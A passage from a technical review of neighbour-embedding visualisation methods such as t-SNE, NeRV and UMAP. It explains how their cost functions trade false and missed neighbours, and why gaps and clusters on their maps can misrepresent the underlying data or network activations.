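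Venna and colleagues also measured how often the five nearest points on the map predicted the wrong class, using four data sets with class labels. Each data set was a random sample of 1,500 points. The table gives the error rates of the four strongest methods. Local MDS is an earlier method by two of the same researchers.

| Data | NeRV | Local MDS | CDA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (26 classes) | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
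| Phonemes (13 classes) | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.098 |
| Satellite images (6 classes) | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| TIMIT speech (41 classes) | 0.626 | 0.637 | 0.643 | 0.633 |

NeRV has the lowest error on two data sets, but on the letters it is far behind CDA.

### What t-SNE changes

Both SNE and NeRV tend to pile up points in the middle of the map. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* calls this the crowding problem and attributes it to how volume grows with distance. If activations are spread evenly in ten dimensions around a point, the region between distance 1 and distance 2 contains 1,023 times as many as the region within distance 1, because doubling the radius multiplies the volume by $2^{10}$. On a flat map, the outer ring has only three times the area of the inner disc. If the map shows the nearest points at the right distance, most of the moderately distant ones have to be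 placed much too far out. Each of them then exerts a weak pull towards the centre, and together these pulls squeeze the points together and close the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE solves this by using a different curve on the map. It keeps the Gaussian for the data but computes closeness on the map from a Student t-distribution, which has a much heavier tail:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

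The curves differ little at short range. SNE's Gaussian falls to half its height at a distance of 0.83, and the t curve at 1. They differ much more at long range, where the Gaussian falls to a hundredth of its height at 2.1 and the t curve at 9.9. A pair with a small p can therefore be several times farther apart on a t-SNE map than on an SNE map before the map's probability is too low. This gives moderately distant points the room they need. But t-SNE also stretches long distances much more than short ones, and Lee, Renard and colleagues (2013) note in *Type 1 and 2 mixtures of Kullback–Leibler divergences as cost functions* that it can't reproduce the distances even of a flat sheet.

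The other change is that t-SNE normalises over all pairs of points at once, whereas SNE does so separately around each point. Its data probabilities are

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n},$$

where n is the number of points. Averaging the two directions ensures that an outlier still has an influence on the cost. Otherwise all of its probabilities would be tiny, and its position on the map would be almost arbitrary. Venna and colleagues interpret the joint version as a search in two steps, in which the user first picks a query point, more often where the map is dense, and then one of its neighbours. In SNE and NeRV all points are equally likely to be the query. Lee and colleagues consider the difference unimportant in practice and say that the joint version mainly simplifies the gradient.

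Venna and colleagues made both changes to NeRV as well and called the result t-NeRV. On the face photographs, predicting each photograph's person from its five nearest points on the map gave an error rate of 0.394 for NeRV and 0.226 for t-NeRV. NeRV crowded several people's photographs together in the centre, while t-NeRV spread the clusters more evenly. But t-NeRV did worse on the original smoothed recall, KL(p,q) with Gaussian curves.

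### Why t-SNE tears

t-SNE minimises KL(P,Q), where P and Q are the joint probabilities of all pairs. This is the direction that punishes missed neighbours, so one might expect t-SNE to squash a sphere as SNE does. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 3,000 points from a sphere and found that SNE squashed it but t-SNE cut it open.

They explain this by the forces between points. The gradient of t-SNE is

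$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}.$$

Once t-SNE has separated two true neighbours, it exerts little force to bring them back together. Suppose a cut has moved them so far apart that q is negligible. In SNE, the pull between them is proportional to their distance on the map, so it is ten times as strong at a distance of 10 as at a distance of 1. t-SNE divides this pull by one plus the square of the distance, so it is only about a fifth as strong at 10 as at 1.

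The cost function leads to the same conclusion. Leaving the normalisation aside, a separated pair adds its p times the squared map distance to the cost of SNE, and its p times log(1 + distance²) to the cost of t-SNE. At a distance of 10, p is multiplied by 100 in SNE and by 4.6 in t-SNE. Squashing the sphere roughly doubles the number of points around every point, which halves the map's probability for each true neighbour and adds about log 2, or 0.69, per point to the cost of either method. The few pairs separated by a long cut can easily add more than that with SNE's Gaussian curve, but they add little with t-SNE's heavy tail, so cutting becomes the better option.

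Venna and colleagues describe t-SNE as maximising recall, because it is the τ = 1 case of t-NeRV. This is correct for recall measured with t-SNE's own probabilities, where a neighbour at the far side of the map still partly counts. Someone who looks only at the points within a small circle would count that neighbour as missed.

Tearing also makes the result less predictable. A sphere can be cut in many places with almost the same loss, and Lee and colleagues point out that each cut is a separate local minimum. They started every run from the same PCA layout to get repeatable maps. From a random start, t-SNE could tear the same data along a different line each time, so a gap that moves between runs is likely to be a cut.

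### Mixing the divergences differently

NeRV also cut the sphere in this experiment when both divergences were weighted equally. The cuts appeared gradually as Lee and colleagues lowered tau. At a tau of 0.95 the map was squashed much like SNE's, and the sphere unfolded without a twist only when tau was near 0.05. This is because KL(p,q) contributes the full spring force of SNE at any tau above zero, and only the force from KL(q,p) fades with distance.

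Lee and colleagues propose a different mixture, which they call Jensen–Shannon embedding (JSE). It compares p and q not with each other but with a blend of the two, $z = (1-\tau)p + \tau q$:

$$D_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,z) + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,z)$$

As τ approaches 1 this becomes KL(p,q), and as it approaches 0 it becomes KL(q,p), just as in NeRV. In between, z can't be close to zero where p is large, so a lost neighbour can raise the objective by only a limited amount. With τ = 0.5, the objective is 0.69 for map A of the three-neighbour example and 0.40 for map B. If the lost neighbour in map A were moved infinitely far away and the nearer one took over its share of the probability, the objective would rise only to 0.85, whereas the NeRV objective would be infinite. All the forces in JSE fade with distance. JSE unfolded the sphere neatly at τ = 0.65, although it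 uses the same Gaussian curve for the data and the map.

They also tried all eight methods on two sets of images, COIL-20 and 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. COIL-20 has 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle, so the photographs of one object form a ring. For small neighbourhoods, JSE kept the most neighbours on both sets, followed by t-SNE, NeRV and SNE. For neighbourhoods of about 3,000 digits, however, JSE and t-SNE beat only PCA, and a method that tries to preserve the order of all distances came first. On COIL-20 the maps changed little with tau, since rings fit in a plane without being torn. The balance between the two errors therefore matters most for data that can't be flattened without tearing.

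Im, Verma and Branson (2018), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding under f-divergences*, consider a whole family of measures. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(P,Q) = \sum_{i\ne j} q_{ij}\, f\!\left(\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}\right),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(P,Q), and −log t gives KL(Q,P). The chi-square divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², puts even more weight on recall, and the Hellinger distance, with f(t) = (√t − 1)², balances recall and precision. Both also penalise a map for giving a point a neighbourhood of the wrong size. Im and colleagues keep t-SNE's heavy-tailed curve for all of them, so their version with KL(P,Q) is close to ordinary t-SNE.

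They argue that a good map of clusters needs recall, because it has to keep the members of each cluster together, but their positions within the cluster don't matter. KL(P,Q) should therefore do well if the perplexity is close to the cluster size. For continuous surfaces they recommend KL(Q,P) with a small perplexity, because a map should reproduce small, nearly flat patches accurately and not break the surface into pieces that look like clusters. The table shows which divergence did best on six data sets, measured by the share of nearest neighbours kept and by the best combination of precision and recall.

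| Data | Structure | Nearest neighbours | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s | continuous | KL(Q,P) | KL(Q,P) |
| Rendered faces | continuous | KL(Q,P), Hellinger | KL(Q,P) |
| Handwritten digits | clusters | KL(P,Q) | chi-square |
| Gene activity in five tumour types | clusters | KL(P,Q) | KL(P,Q) |
| Newsgroup articles | hierarchy | chi-square | chi-square |
| ImageNet image features | hierarchy | chi-square | chi-square |

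The results mostly fit the argument, but there are only two data sets of each type. The argument is also incomplete for continuous surfaces. On the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, KL(P,Q) broke the surface into separate pieces and KL(Q,P) gave a smoother map. But KL(Q,P) barely penalises missed neighbours, so a preference for precision doesn't by itself explain why it left the sheet whole. Nor does KL(Q,P) always keep a surface whole, since it cut the sphere in Venna and colleagues' work. Unlike a Swiss roll, a sphere can't be flattened without errors. Im and colleagues say they know of no theory for the continuous case.

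Blending the two directions did not change the map gradually either. With only a tenth of the weight on KL(P,Q), the map of the Swiss roll looked more like the broken one. (Im and colleagues call the even blend Jensen–Shannon, but it is the mixture that NeRV uses at τ = 0.5, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from Jensen–Shannon.) Some differences between maps may come from the optimisation rather than the divergence. When Im and colleagues optimised a reformulated version of the same cost, they often reached a lower value than with ordinary gradient descent, especially at small perplexities.

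### Attraction, repulsion and UMAP

The balance can also be changed without touching the divergence. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, split the gradient of t-SNE into a pull between neighbours and a push between all points, and multiply the pull by a factor ρ, called the exaggeration. Up to a constant, the gradient becomes

$$\rho\sum_j p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j) - \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2(y_i-y_j), \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2},$$

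where Z is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. Ordinary t-SNE has ρ = 1 for most of its run, though modern programs use 12 for the first 250 steps to help clusters form.

Böhm and colleagues drew maps of all 70,000 MNIST digits at different values of ρ. The clusters swell when ρ is below 1 and become more compact when it is above 1, and at high values several merge. The researchers conclude that strong repulsion is better for separate clusters and keeps more of each point's nearest neighbours, while strong attraction is better for continuous structures. Exaggeration therefore differs from tau, because it changes how many neighbours the map keeps as well as which kind of error it makes, and the loss function is no longer a KL divergence when ρ is not 1.

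UMAP, which McInnes and colleagues published in 2018, looks quite different from t-SNE on paper. Its graph links each point to 15 neighbours by default, and each link has a weight $v_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. UMAP then arranges the points so that closeness on the map, $w_{ij}$, matches these weights, using the cost

$$\sum_{i\ne j} v_{ij}\bigl(\log v_{ij}-\log w_{ij}\bigr) + \sum_{i\ne j} (1-v_{ij})\bigl(\log(1-v_{ij})-\log(1-w_{ij})\bigr).$$

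The first term is large when linked points are far apart on the map, so it penalises missed neighbours. The second is large when unlinked points are close together, so it penalises false neighbours. The formula does not normalise over all points, and it gives no reason to expect UMAP to penalise false neighbours unusually weakly.

In practice, UMAP does not compute the whole second term. For each pull between linked points, it applies only five pushes from randomly chosen points, a shortcut called negative sampling. For the MNIST digits, each point receives roughly 75 of 69,999 possible pushes per step. Böhm and colleagues showed mathematically that the shortcut greatly weakens the repulsion, and confirmed this with a version of UMAP that computes the repulsion without sampling. They also replaced the link weights with ones and zeros and simplified the closeness curve, and neither change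 made much difference to the map. The resulting map resembles a t-SNE map with ρ of about 4. If UMAP shows tighter clusters than t-SNE for the same activations, the likely reason is this shortcut, and the extra tightness is not evidence about the network.

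## Does a gap between clusters on the map mean a gap in the data?

If a layer's activations form compact groups that are far apart, a t-SNE map will normally show those groups, and mathematicians have proved this under certain conditions. But someone reading a map has to infer groups among the activations from gaps on the map, which is much less reliable. Even though t-SNE doesn't use class labels, it can produce exactly the same map from data with wide gaps and data with almost no gaps.

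### What the proofs guarantee

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gave the first proof that t-SNE visibly separates clusters. The proof assumes that distances within each cluster are all about the same and that distances between clusters are much larger. Under these assumptions, t-SNE very probably produces a map on which any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it. Samples from several log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian, meet these assumptions if the distributions are far enough apart. The paper also gives theoretical evidence that t-SNE recovers part of the cluster structure when the assumptions fail.

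In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) analysed the opening phase of a t-SNE run, when the program exaggerates the attraction between neighbours. They proved that this phase recovers well-separated clusters and connected it to spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix.

These results apply to a narrow range of data. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) note in *EmbedOR* that many simple data sets with obvious clusters don't meet the condition in the 2018 proof. For example, a long, thin cluster fails because the distances within it vary too much. The condition also becomes stricter as the number of points grows, and the proof covers a version of t-SNE that differs from the ones in common software. If a t-SNE map has no clusters, the activations probably don't form compact and widely separated groups, but they may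 form groups of another kind.

### Two data sets with the same map

The converse fails because of how t-SNE turns distances into probabilities. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between activations i and j, and add a constant C to the squared distance of every pair. The probability that i picks j as its neighbour becomes

$$\frac{\exp\left(-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\exp\left(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)} = p_{j|i}.$$

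The constant contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels at every width $\sigma_i$. The perplexity at each width is therefore unchanged, and the search for the right width ends at the same value. t-SNE uses nothing from the data except these probabilities, so a run from the same starting positions produces the same map.

Points with the enlarged distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, and each adds $C/2$ to their squared distance.

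Suppose two large clusters have squared distances of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these values to 101 and 109, which reduces the ratio between them from 9 to about 1.08.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
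| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Ratio of the two distances | 3 | 1.04 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities at σ = 1 | 55 | 55 |

In the original data, points in the other cluster are three times as far away as points in the same cluster. After the change they are only 4% farther away, and the data are hardly clustered at all by the silhouette score. But the probabilities depend on the difference between the squared distances, which is 8 in both columns, so the two data sets have the same t-SNE map.

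Lee and Verleysen described this invariance in 2011. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) apply it to clusters in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They prove that any data set divided into clusters of at least two points has what they call an impostor, a second data set for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps at every perplexity. (A possible final map is one on which the forces on every point balance.) The impostor's average silhouette score can be any chosen fraction of the original's, above 0 and up to 1. They prove similar results for two other measures of cluster separation, the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices. In their most extreme example, half of the points share one spot on the map and the rest share another, so the map has a silhouette score of 1, but the score of the data can be any number between 0 and 1.

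Bergam and colleagues also made an impostor of a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They scaled all the squared distances between cells so that the largest was a small number ε, then added 1 to each, so that they all lay between 1 and 1 + ε. Finally, they computed coordinates that fit these distances. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor are almost impossible to tell apart, but a plot of all the pairwise distances shows far weaker clusters in the impostor.

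Comparing neighbours cannot reveal the difference between the two data sets, because adding a constant never changes which of two points is closer. Each point of the impostor has the same neighbours as in the original, in the same order, so a given map has the same trustworthiness and continuity for both data sets. The impostor's map shows over-separation, meaning that the gap on the map is wider than the separation in the data warrants, but it need not have more false or missed neighbours than the original's map.

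Exact impostors also need many dimensions. The construction spreads n points over n − 1 of them, so 10,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each can't be an exact impostor of more clearly clustered data. Approximate impostors are possible in fewer dimensions. Bergam and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, made impostors of varying strength and reduced them with PCA before running t-SNE, as many researchers do. The invariance was no longer exact, but data with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

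### Small changes and very different maps

The same invariance makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce for n points, such as one with two clusters and one with ten, can come from two data sets whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than 1%. The same holds for any smaller percentage above zero.

The proof starts from any two data sets that give the two maps. Shrinking both data sets and adding a constant to their squared distances doesn't change the maps, but it brings all the distances in both sets close to 1. Both data sets approach a regular simplex, and therefore each other. t-SNE can therefore produce any of its maps from data arbitrarily close to a regular simplex. To illustrate this, Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances in a 200-point simplex by at most 1% and obtained very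 different maps.

They designed these changes to produce particular maps, and random measurement errors of the same size might not have that effect. The result matters most for layers where the distances between activations are nearly equal, as Schulte and Rügamer found in the early layers of language models. There the map depends entirely on small differences in distance, and its gaps look the same whether those differences reflect a weak but real pattern or chance variation in the sample.

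### One point in the middle

Adding a single point to the data can also remove clusters from the map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from a mixture of two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data and reran t-SNE, the clusters disappeared. A PCA plot of the same data kept both clusters and showed the new point between them. Tests with 1,000 and 5,000 points gave the same result.

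In high dimensions, most points in a data set are closer to its centre than to each other. If a Gaussian has a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two random points from it are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. A point added at the centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others. For each of them, t-SNE assigns the added point much of the probability that would otherwise go to members of the same cluster, so it gathers them around the added point.

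The effect grows as the perplexity falls. At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour, and Bergam and colleagues prove that one added point can then make two very different data sets indistinguishable. One of their examples is a regular simplex, which has a silhouette score of 0 however it is divided, and the other has two clusters and a score of 0.42. The experiments show similar damage at the higher perplexities used in practice.

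They also tested text vectors from a language model, using RoBERTa to represent each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics as 1,024 numbers. They divided the articles into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and made each extra point by averaging the centre of one group with ten random articles. Adding 220 such points, about 10% of the data, halved the original articles' silhouette score on the t-SNE map, a measure of how well they cluster by topic.

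Bergam and colleagues chose these positions to do as much damage as possible, and they don't estimate how often ordinary data contain such points. But a researcher can add one for an ordinary reason, such as including the average activation in the data before running t-SNE to mark the centre on the plot.

### Outliers that join the crowd

Points far from the rest of the data have much less effect on a t-SNE map, and the map may not show that they are far away. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by taking the width of the widest empty strip that separates it from all other points and dividing it by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. They prove that on any final t-SNE map this number is at most 3.266, plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. The bound is the same no matter how far the outlier is from the other points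 in the data.

t-SNE gives even an isolated point a full set of neighbour probabilities, so an outlier always keeps a share of at least 1/(2n) of the joint probabilities in the data, where n is the number of points. Its share of the joint probabilities on the map shrinks as it moves away from the other points. Beyond a certain distance, the attraction on it exceeds the repulsion, and it moves back towards them.

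In practice the suppression is much stronger than the bound requires. In the experiments, outliers were seldom above 0.2 on this scale, and in some maps they were in the middle of the other points. For one experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, from a dataset with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. Each transaction was described by 30 numbers, and all of the frauds in the sample were outliers by the paper's definition. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in.

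The result was similar for the BBC articles. Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 outliers, about half the number of articles, with values between 0.8 and 1 on the same scale. The topic clusters on the t-SNE map did not deteriorate, although adding a fifth as many well-placed points in the middle of the data had damaged them badly.

When researchers added up to 100 outliers to a mixture of two Gaussians, the outliers dominated the PCA plot, while t-SNE kept the two clusters and attached the outliers to them. The t-SNE result may suit someone who only wants to see the topics. But a researcher may be looking for an input that the network handles in an unusual way, and a t-SNE map can put that input at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

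### How UMAP differs

Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change which points UMAP links either, since every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. But it can change the weights of the links, so UMAP is not exactly invariant to the change. Bergam and colleagues' UMAP maps of the blood cells and their impostor had similar clusters in different positions. UMAP was also as unstable as t-SNE on data close to a regular simplex.

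On 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, adding one point in the middle distorted the UMAP map less than the t-SNE map, though adding several changed the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, but it often placed them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge. On the BBC articles, this sometimes made the topic clusters worse. Bergam and colleagues regard these comparisons as preliminary, and they prove no theorems about UMAP.

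### Clusters that don't appear

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters when nobody has tampered with the data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Cluster Embedding*, tested it on six data sets of between 58,000 and 11 million points. They first turned each data set into a matrix of neighbour similarities and regarded it as clusterable if most of the high similarities fell within groups. By this standard all six had clusters, but t-SNE showed them on only one, the MNIST digits, and even there many points were scattered between the clusters. Three of the other maps looked like a diamond made of many small groups, and two were nearly featureless balls. UMAP did better on some of the data, including readings from ten engines, which it separated correctly. It showed no clusters in a set of radar measurements of forests.

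Yang and colleagues ran t-SNE for ten times the usual number of steps, but this did not help. They argue that a map with a lower KL divergence can be worse at showing clusters, because t-SNE matches small neighbourhoods rather than large groups. They also tried an exaggeration factor of 12 for the whole run, which brought out some clusters but broke up others.

Their own method changes the balance between attraction and repulsion as the map develops. With $w_{ij}$ for the closeness of two points on the map, as before, the cost apart from constants is

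$$-\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log w_{ij} + s\sum_{i\ne j}w_{ij}.$$

The first sum pulls neighbours together and the second, scaled by s, pushes all points apart. In t-SNE, 1/s is the sum of all $w_{ij}$. Yang and colleagues instead base 1/s half on the average closeness of all pairs and half on the average closeness of neighbours. As neighbours come together, 1/s rises above its value in t-SNE, so the repulsion weakens and the groups become more compact. Their method showed clear clusters on all six data sets.

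They then asked 40 people in a laboratory and 300 online to move a slider that changed s, for four of the data sets, and choose the map that showed the clusters best. The median choice had less repulsion than t-SNE on every data set and was closer to the new method. However, the participants saw no class labels and were told to look for clusters. Their preference for compact groups is evidence about how people judge maps, but it doesn't show that the groups are in the data.

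To check the clusters on their maps against the data, Yang and colleagues outlined them by hand and sorted the similarity matrix by cluster. Most of the similarities fell into blocks along the diagonal, so most neighbours do belong to the same cluster. But a continuous chain of points cut into a few long segments would also give blocks, because only the points near a cut have neighbours on the other side. The check is therefore better evidence for the grouping than for the gaps between groups. Another 2021 paper by three of these researchers, cited by Bergam and colleagues, found that real data sets of this kind don't satisfy the separation condition that Arora and colleagues use to prove that t-SNE reveals clusters.

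### Gaps that cut through continuous data

A map can put gaps in a chain of this kind. De Bodt and colleagues describe maps of 3,450 human genotypes from 26 populations, on which t-SNE and UMAP form clusters of people with shared recent ancestry. A child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster, even though the child's genotype lies between the two clusters. They also mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue, sampled over several months. The main pattern in these data is gradual development over time. Two other methods showed this pattern, but UMAP broke it into separate clusters, and t-SNE did so even more.

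Saidi and colleagues tried to measure how far such methods drive close points apart. Since plain distances can be misleading in noisy data, they first define a distance of their own. They link each point to its 15 nearest neighbours and calculate the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of every link,

$$\kappa(x,y) = 1 - W(\mu_x,\mu_y).$$

Here W is the smallest average number of steps along the links needed to move the neighbours of x onto the neighbours of y. If x and y have the same neighbours, nothing has to move and κ is 1. If this link is the only short route between their neighbourhoods, κ can be as low as −2, and the link is likely to be a bridge between two groups. Saidi and colleagues multiply the length of each link by a factor that rises as κ falls, then use the shortest path through the rescaled links as the new distance.

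On artificial data, the new distance identified most of the false bridges. Among points from separate noisy circles, an average of 140 links joined different circles, but only 2 of them were among the shortest third by the new distance. For blood cells, keeping the shortest third cut the links between different cell types by a factor of nearly seven. Keeping a random third would have cut them by a factor of three, so the evidence from real data is weaker than the factor of seven suggests.

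They then took the shortest third of the links in five data sets and measured how long these links were on each map. The table gives the average lengths, standardised so that maps of different sizes are comparable. A lower number means the map keeps these pairs closer together. EmbedOR is Saidi and colleagues' mapping method based on the new distance.

| Data | EmbedOR | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
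| MNIST digits | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | −0.48 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Stem cells over time | −0.62 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| Retinal cells | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Chimpanzee brain tissue | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.29 |

UMAP places close pairs farther apart than t-SNE does on four of the five data sets. On the digits, for example, it puts a wide gap between 1s and 4s and between 1s and 7s, although many short links join them. t-SNE does worst on the stem cells, which change gradually over time. The comparison favours EmbedOR because EmbedOR tries to preserve the same distance that is used to decide which pairs count as close. This does not affect the comparison between t-SNE and UMAP.

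An average over short links can also miss a serious break, because cutting a long progression into pieces stretches only the links at the cuts, which may be a small fraction of the total. On the chimpanzee tissue, t-SNE scores almost as well as EmbedOR, although de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE broke up the developmental progression in related data.

### The case for t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which makes impostors possible but also helps it handle noise. Suppose every activation contains random noise with a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions. The noise adds about 4,000 to the squared distance between any two points, and this amount typically varies by only about 126 from pair to pair, so t-SNE ignores most of it. A method that tries to reproduce the distances themselves would have to fit nearly equal distances into a plane.

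Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. They sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE map still showed two clusters. In such cases the gap on the map exaggerates the ratio of the distances but correctly shows that there are two groups. Readers still can't tell from the gap's width whether the groups are far apart compared with the spread within them.

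Real text can behave the same way. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, using 768-dimensional vectors from a language model. Nearly all pairs of vectors were about the same distance apart. Multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve distances, gave a fuzzy map without useful structure, and the first two components of PCA captured less than 7% of the variance. t-SNE and UMAP both produced many clusters that matched recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

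Researchers disagree about whether such successes justify using these maps to explore data. In biology, Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for this purpose because they often misrepresent neighbours and clusters in single-cell data. Some critics have compared the maps to art or reading tea leaves and want researchers to stop using them entirely.

De Bodt and colleagues, who include Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, defend the maps as a source of hypotheses. They compare the maps to a microscope and list discoveries from their own work, including unexpected clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts. Maps have also helped researchers find duplicated samples and wrong labels. De Bodt and colleagues add that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices, and arguably distort data more by forcing every point into a discrete group, yet attract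 less criticism.

De Bodt and colleagues agree with the critics that distances between clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map don't indicate distances in the original data, and that a map can suggest clusters that don't exist. They say that nobody should base a definitive scientific claim on a two-dimensional map without independent tests. Their defence therefore depends on researchers running those tests, and they cite a 2025 paper by Jeon and colleagues on how often researchers misuse the maps.

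## What happens when labels help to place the points?

The maps in the previous section had misleading gaps even though they used no labels. Supervised projections use labels, so they can also create gaps that follow the classes. *Doubly supervised embedding based on class labels and intrinsic clusters* (Reddy, 2015) says that most of these methods try to make classes easier to separate, which generally distorts the original relationships a good deal. The kind of distortion depends on where the labels enter the calculation. They may change the distances, define a new measure of distance, set the width of each point's neighbourhood, or form part of the objective.

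False and missed neighbours are still defined by the original distances, which ignore the labels. If a map places two similar activations far apart because their classes differ, that is an error by this definition, even if the user wanted them apart.

### Adding distance between classes

Locally linear embedding (LLE) describes each point as a weighted combination of its nearest neighbours, with weights that sum to 1. It then looks for positions on the map that the same weights reproduce. In the supervised version, which de Ridder, Kouropteva and colleagues, in *Supervised locally linear embedding*, put into a common framework, all distances between different classes increase by a fixed amount before LLE picks the neighbours:

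$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \alpha\,\max(\Delta)\,\Lambda_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance between points i and j, max(Δ) is the largest distance in the data, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. $\Lambda_{ij}$ is 1 if the two points have different classes and 0 if they share one. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, and Minch (2023), in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, repeats the slip, but both describe the method correctly in words.)

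If the largest distance is 10 and α is 0.5, the amount added to distances between classes is 5. A point of another class at distance 1 is then treated as if it were at distance 6, while a point of the same class at distance 4 keeps its distance and becomes the closer of the two. If LLE has room for only one of them among the neighbours, it drops the true neighbour and chooses the more distant point. A neighbour from another class still ranks ahead of same-class points only if they are more than 5 farther away. The added amount also depends only on the most distant pair of points, so one outlier that raises the largest distance to 40 would raise the added amount to 20 for the whole data set.

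At α = 1, every pair from different classes is at least as far apart as any two points were originally, so LLE takes all neighbours from a point's own class if the class is large enough. LLE then has a trivial solution that puts all members of a class at the same spot. Any combination of them with weights that sum to 1 is also that spot, so LLE reproduces every position without error. In an example by De Ridder and colleagues, 150 iris flowers from three species become three dots. The map loses all true neighbours from other species and doesn't show which flowers of a species are similar. At α = 0.01, some of the structure within each species survives.

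Isomap measures distance along chains of neighbouring points and then arranges the points to match those distances. Its supervised versions make distances grow faster between classes than within them. In the one that Minch describes, a pair at original distance d gets the new distance

$$D = \begin{cases} \sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\sigma}} & \text{same class}\\[1ex] e^{d^2/2\sigma}-d_0 & \text{different classes}\end{cases}$$

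where σ adjusts to the density of the data and $d_0$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The table gives some values.

| d²/σ | Same class | Different classes, d₀ = 0 | Different classes, d₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 7.39 | 6.89 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 90.0 | 89.5 |

When $d_0$ = 0, every point is closer to all other members of its class than to any point outside it, however the data are arranged. With a positive $d_0$, very close points from different classes can remain neighbours. In the last column, a pair from different classes at d²/σ = 0.1 is still closer than a pair from the same class at d²/σ = 1. Larger distances between classes still grow exponentially, while distances within a class level off near 1. Each point's neighbours within its class stay in the same order, but the more distant ones end up almost equally far away.

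UMAP can also use labels. Its documentation introduces this option with the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. On the map made without labels, coats, shirts and pullovers overlap, which the documentation describes as unsurprising because these garments can look very similar. The example then uses the labels to separate the garments better, although the overlap probably represented the pictures accurately.

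With categorical labels, supervised UMAP weakens the links in the neighbour graph between points of different classes. It treats points with the label −1 as unlabelled. A setting called the target weight controls how much the labels count relative to the data. At the default of 0.5, UMAP multiplies a link between classes by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and then rescales each point's links so that the strongest is 1 again. A point with neighbours in both classes therefore loses almost all its attraction to the other class, which explains how supervised UMAP could split the randomly coloured cluster in the first section. But a point whose neighbours all belong to another class stays among them, because the rescaling undoes the change. The labels also don't create links between distant members of a class, so two separate groups with the same label needn't merge, whereas they would in supervised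 LLE at α = 1.

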